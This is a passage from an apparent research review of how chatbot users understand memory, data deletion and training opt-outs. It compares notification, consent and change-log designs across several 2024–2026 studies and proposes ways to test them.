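People revised more with MemoAnalyzer than with the panel, but there is less evidence that it improved their understanding. Twenty-nine of the 36 participants said the notifications made them more aware of privacy, and 24 said they understood private information better, but the researchers didn't test them on how memory works. Nineteen trusted the plug-in more, which could be good or bad.

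In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), by contrast, people talked to a chatbot called Day and only afterwards saw the memories it had stored, how significant it had rated them, and its strategies for the conversation. The researchers asked whether this information felt accurate, invasive or helpful, and whether people would have liked to see it from the start. Such interviews can reveal how people react to a list of memories, but not whether seeing the list made anyone better at predicting what Day would remember next.

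Some people may not want a chatbot to announce its memories. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), based on interviews with users of AI companions, distinguishes between using something from the past, making the connection explicit, and announcing that one remembers it. In one role-play, a companion dropped a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder that it had stored earlier. Saying "I remember that you're afraid of thunder" would have made it clearer that the companion was using a stored memory, but it would also have made the scene worse. A small list beside the reply could disclose the same memory without interrupting the story.

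### Opting in and out

Designers hope that wording and layout also affect what people choose to do with their chats. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, a Swiss experiment, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 people ask a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then invited them to donate the anonymised conversation to train an open-source model. They showed some people a plain text explanation and others a label modelled on the ones on food packaging. They also let some people limit how researchers used the data and how long they kept it, while others could only accept or decline.

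Neither feature made a detectable difference to how many people donated. About 188 of the 205 (91.7%) agreed to donate, which left little room for any design to increase the number. But the detailed controls made people feel more in control, and many used them to restrict what happened to their data. The main measures were the donation decision, perceived risk and trust, so the study provides little evidence on whether people understood what training on their chats would involve.

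People were less willing to share their data in another setting. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, an AI tool for small businesses. Before using it, people chose between "Opt in", "Opt out" and "Learn more" for sharing their data with researchers, and those who opted out could still use the whole tool. Eighteen of the 48 users opted out. In the British survey of chatbot users, only 7.1% had opted out of training, but they had to find the setting themselves, whereas BizChat asked everyone. The two groups were also deciding about different uses of their data, so the comparison only suggests that asking directly matters.

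Defaults probably matter too. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, draws on earlier research on cookies and privacy choices, which found that interfaces and defaults determine what most users declare. If most users leave a company's training setting at its default, whether on or off, the company learns little about what they want.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends that messaging services ask for permission before training on people's data, and keep that choice separate from the choice to use an AI feature. It also recommends telling users that an opt-out applies only to the future, because data already used for training stays in the models. This would directly address the belief, held by 36% in the British survey, that an opt-out would make a model lose what it had learned. However, the paper reports no test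 of the wording.

### Five designs compared

Here "partly tested" means that someone has tried a similar design, or has measured only some of the three outcomes.

| Design | Mistaken belief it addresses | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when a memory is saved | "It saves only what I ask it to" | Partly tested | MemoAnalyzer's pop-up changed behaviour, but it listed inferences, not newly saved memories |
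| List of memories used in a reply | "It forgets me between chats", or "It learned this from someone else" | Partly tested | MemoAnalyzer linked inferences to their sources, but not whole replies |
| Separate controls for memory and training | "If I turn off memory, my chats can't train the model" | Partly tested | The Swiss controls increased people's sense of control, but covered only donated chats |
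| Plain statement of what deletion does | "Deleting a chat removes it from the model" | Proposed | *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends a similar statement for opt-outs |
| Dated change log | "If it got worse, they must have retrained it" | Proposed | None of the experiments above tested one |

None of the five designs is rated simply "tested", because none of these experiments both used the design itself and checked whether it corrected the belief.

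Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT starts most memory updates itself, which in principle is a strong reason to notify users when it saves something. But most of the 40 interviewees hadn't noticed any notification. People could also learn to ignore a notice that appears dozens of times a day. A chatbot could interrupt users only for sensitive details, such as a diagnosis, and collect the rest in a weekly list.

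Separate controls can correct the belief that storage and training are the same thing only if people notice that there are two controls. A single switch labelled "Chat history and training" encourages that belief. Two adjacent switches, one for what the chatbot can use in later chats and one for what the company can use in later models, would at least suggest a difference.

The deletion statement would be the cheapest to test. For ChatGPT, it might say: "This deletes the chat, usually within 30 days. It doesn't delete saved memories or change models we have already trained." Researchers could randomly show people this or the current wording, then ask what remains in each place. In the British survey, 52.6% wrongly expected a model to lose what it had learned from deleted chats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one share, *p*₁, to another, *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level,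 each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. For a fall of ten points, from 52.6% to 42.6%, that comes to about 390 per group. For a fall of 20 points, about 90 would be enough. Either is affordable for an online study. The researchers should also give people a saved memory to delete, because someone who answers correctly might still leave it there.

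A change log would need a more careful test. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) proposes that AI agents record where each memory came from and why they kept or forgot it, so that people can find the cause of an apparent lapse. A dated log of new models, default settings and system prompts would apply this idea to the whole product. In spring 2026, for example, Claude Code users could have learned from such a log that the drop in default effort didn't involve new model weights.

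But a log can list only what the company knows about. It would have omitted the bugs of August 2025 until Anthropic found them, and running the same tests every day might have revealed them sooner. People might also start blaming every bad answer on the latest entry. Researchers could check this by giving two groups the same frozen model and showing one of them a log that mentions a recent update to a different product. If that group complained more, the log would have given people a new folk theory about bad answers in place of their old one.
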